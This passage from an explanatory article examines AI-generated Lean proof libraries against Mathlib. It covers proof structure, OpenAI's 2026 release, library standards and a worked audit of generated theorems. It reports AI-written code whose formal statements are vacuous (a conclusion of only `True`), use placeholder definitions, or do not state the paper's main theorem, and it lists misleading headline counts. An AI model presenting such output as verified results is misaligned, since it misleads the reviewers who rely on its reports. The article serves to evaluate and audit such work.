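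Aryal therefore turned to the proof terms that the kernel checks, removed the names and compared which kinds of steps each library uses. OpenAI's mix of steps was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of Mathlib. Part of this gap comes from automation. Tactics such as `omega`, which handles integer arithmetic, write a long certificate into the proof term when they prove a goal. Counting each certificate as one step lowers OpenAI's figure to 3.7. The figure for the human research projects falls from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within Mathlib's normal variation.

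The clearest difference is in the use of intermediate claims, which a Lean proof states with the tactic `have`. If a claim takes s steps to prove and the proof uses it u times, stating it once saves (u − 1) · s steps and adds about u + 1. A 50-step claim used three times saves 100 steps and adds about 4, while a claim used once saves nothing. In OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in the human research projects.

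OpenAI's proofs also leave out claims that would have helped. Aryal removed every intermediate claim, looked for repeated pieces of argument, and calculated how much naming those pieces could shorten the proofs. The table shows how much of that reduction the original proofs achieved.

| Library | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
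| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |

OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's as well, but mostly because more of them call automation (21% against 4%).

Several confounds limit these comparisons. Mathlib's reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them, so part of the difference may be between reviewed and unreviewed code. Most of OpenAI's projects aim at one result, whereas Mathlib's lemmas are meant for reuse. The human research projects that Aryal compiled are the best control for this, but they come from only two efforts. Mathlib has also recently switched from `omega` to a newer tactic, `lia`, and counting them as different tactics would have increased OpenAI's distance from Mathlib by 13%. Some old code is lost because it doesn't compile with a new version of Lean. In one of the smaller collections, solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 67% of the theorems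 no longer compiled, and long proofs were the most likely to fail.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared whole libraries instead of single proofs. It measured four libraries that AI systems wrote with little human review, two in which people review every contribution, and Mathlib's archive, a separate collection of one-off proofs by the Mathlib community.

| Measure | Mathlib and two other human-written libraries | Four AI-generated libraries | Mathlib's archive |
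|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
| Type-class instances | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% | 6.4% |
| Private declarations | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3.3% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 44–54% | 19% |

An instance records in Lean that an object fits a general definition, for example that the integers form a ring, so every theorem about rings applies to them automatically. Other files can't use a private declaration, and anyone who cites a theorem has to supply its explicit arguments by hand. All three measures therefore affect how easily others can build on the code.

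The archive resembles the AI-generated libraries in its intermediate claims but resembles Mathlib in the other three rows. One-off proofs may need many intermediate claims whoever writes them, so the first row is weak evidence against the AI-generated code. The other rows are stronger evidence, and they also matter for a run that feeds its theorems back, because a later file can't cite a private lemma. In Atlas, the library with the most private declarations, 61% of the text is in declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino haven't yet tested whether any of these measures match reviewers' judgments of quality.

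### OpenAI's October 2026 release

The projects that Aryal studied belong to the largest release of AI mathematics so far. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the papers contain 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, including a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt.

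As with the unit distance conjecture, mathematicians had posed the problems. The release is strong evidence that AI systems can prove theorems, but little evidence about whether they can find theorems worth proving.

Counting the papers that came with Lean code overestimates how many main results Lean has checked. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the OpenAI papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed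 that the code covered every main result.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the whole release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process, in which people read, criticise and generalise it. They now argue that a flood of unreadable proofs will exhaust the attention this process needs. The low number of withdrawals doesn't answer this objection, which is about the effort of reading and understanding the proofs. But mathematicians had asked for answers to these problems, so at least some readers were waiting. The objection is much stronger against a generator that poses its own questions, because nobody is waiting for the answers.

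### What a human-maintained library requires

Library maintainers apply stricter standards than the kernel does. When Mathlib's maintainers accept code, they agree to keep it working indefinitely, as Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* explains. Their slogan is that "zero `sorry`s is a starting point, not an end point". They want definitions that apply as broadly as possible, so Mathlib's calculus covers the p-adic numbers as well as the real numbers. They also want theorems with the weakest possible hypotheses and the strongest possible conclusions. A generated theorem about mutual divisibility that needlessly assumes *a* is even would still fail this standard if the library had no other version.

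A theorem must also fit the library's scope. Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib* advises contributors to ask whether mathematics departments normally teach or study the material and whether it matches the maintainers' interests. If not, they can publish a separate library that builds on Mathlib. The maintainers prefer many small submissions to one large one. Just under 2,000 submissions were open in September 2025, so a generator that submitted 1,000 theorems one at a time would increase the backlog by about half.

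Mathlib allows AI-written code, but contributors must name the AI tools they used and explain how they used them. They must also understand all of the code they submit and be able to vouch for it. According to the contribution rules, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards as of March 2026, and contributors who don't want to learn Lean make more work for the maintainers than they save.

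The disclosure rule grew out of a discussion in the Lean community's chat in late 2025. Violeta Hernández, a user there, argued that AI tools make decisions that the person using them may not notice, so a reviewer has to know about them. For example, a February 2026 thread in the same chat involved AI-generated code in which a statement named after the Fejér kernel identity, a formula in analysis, had only `True` as its conclusion, much like the placeholder definition of congruent numbers that Porto found.

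Buzzard (2026) predicted in *sloplib* that if AI tools wrote up a whole theory, the code would be hard to maintain, with proofs ten times as long as necessary and lemmas that shouldn't exist separately. According to thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed keeping such code in a separate "merely true" library that tolerates duplicates, narrow statements and missing documentation. In Tau Ceti, a large library that AI systems write and maintain, people set and review the plans. LeanFrontier relies on mechanical checks to keep out noise and duplicates.

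Acceptance into LeanFrontier shows that a theorem passed automated filters, while acceptance into Mathlib shows that experienced people wanted the theorem enough to maintain it. Seven leading Lean and Mathlib developers prefer Mathlib's higher standard. Alonso (2026) reports in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* that they consider a poor formalization of a known result worse than none.

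Even acceptance by people doesn't show that a theorem is new. Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 proofs by GPT-f, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these were shorter proofs of theorems already in the library. Acceptance is also a poor measure of a whole run unless the submissions are a random sample of its output, and MathlibLemma's were hand-picked.

### An audit of 1,000 theorems

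Suppose a run started from Mathlib files, wrote 8,000 statements and proved 1,000 of them. The figures here are invented, but the order of the checks would suit most runs. Automated checks come first because they can cover every theorem.

| Step | Theorems removed | Theorems left |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild everything from scratch and list the axioms | 10 | 990 |
| Look for contradictory hypotheses and placeholder definitions | 40 | 950 |
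| Try standard tactics | 250 | 700 |
| Search Mathlib for matches | 420 | 280 |
| Group close variants and keep one from each group | 190 | 90 |

The auditor should fix the versions of Lean and Mathlib before starting, since both the proofs and the duplicate count depend on them.

The auditor also needs to know how often the filters make mistakes. To test the Mathlib search, the auditor can reword 200 Mathlib theorems and count how many the search finds. Suppose it finds 170, or 85%. If real duplicates are as hard to find as the reworded theorems, and the search never rejects a new theorem, then the run contained about 420 / 0.85 = 494 duplicates, and about 74 of them are still among the 280 survivors. With 200 test theorems, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 89%, so about 50 to 110 duplicates could remain. If the search had found 85% of only 40 test theorems, that range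 would have been about 30 to 170.

The filters may also have removed good theorems. The tactics and the Mathlib search together rejected 670. Suppose a mathematician reads 60 of these at random and would have kept none. If an event doesn't happen in n random trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. For 60 trials that is 5%, so the rejected pile could still contain up to 33 good theorems. Reading 300 and still finding none would lower the limit to 1%, or about seven.

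Two mathematicians from the relevant fields should then judge all 90 survivors independently. The auditor mixes in 90 ordinary Mathlib lemmas on the same topics so that the readers don't know which statements came from the run. At five minutes per statement, each reader needs 15 hours. Suppose both readers would add nine of the generated theorems and 40 of the Mathlib lemmas to a library. The Mathlib figure shows how strict the readers are, which we need to know to tell whether nine out of 90 is a poor result or a respectable one.

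For a larger run, readers would need to judge a sample. If 9,000 theorems survived the filters and readers approved ten out of a random 100, they would probably approve between 5% and 18% of the full set, or 450 to 1,600 theorems.

The nine approved theorems still need a literature search, which should include older books and papers. If the search finds five of them, the auditor should describe the other four as theorems with no known source, not as new.

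To test usefulness, the auditor can give a prover 100 statements that played no part in the run, once with the 90 surviving theorems and once with 90 random Mathlib lemmas from the same files. The random lemmas serve as a control, since any extra material might help. Suppose the prover solves 40 statements with the random lemmas and 44 with the run's theorems, with six solved only with the run's theorems and two only with the random lemmas. If neither set were better, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 statements and the same rates, the split would be 60 to 20, which would almost never happen by chance.

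The run's operator could now publish several headlines, most of them misleading:

| Headline | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1,000 machine-checked theorems | Ten rely on `sorry` or an extra axiom, and another 40 are vacuous or use placeholder definitions |
| 700 non-trivial theorems | Mathlib already has at least 420 of them |
| 280 theorems that are new to Mathlib | Between 50 and 110 are probably duplicates, and the 280 are variants of only 90 |
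| Nine theorems that experts would add to a library | Fair, if the report also gives the 90 they read and the result for Mathlib's own lemmas |

A full report would give every row of the filtering table, the error rates of the filters, and the readers' ratings. Jiang and colleagues also recommend disclosing the model, the tools, the compute and any human help. The auditor should publish the rejected theorems too, with the reason for each rejection, so that others can check the filters.

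The cost per theorem also depends on which count the operator uses. If the run cost $500, each proved theorem cost 50 cents, but each theorem that the readers would add cost about $56, and each one without a known source cost $125. These figures exclude the 30 hours of reading.
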